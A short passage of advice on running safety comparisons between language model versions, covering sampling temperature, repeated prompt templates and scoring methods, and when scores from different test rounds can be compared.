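The tester should use the temperature at which people will use the model, because temperature 0 isn't always the cautious choice. In Broadwater's results, GPT-OSS failed about 8% of the time at temperature 0 and 3% at 0.8. To claim that the new version is also safer under other settings, a developer has to repeat the comparison with at least one other prompt template and scoring method. If the reference model's score shifts between rounds, the tester can compare versions within the new round with each other, but not with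 scores from the old round.
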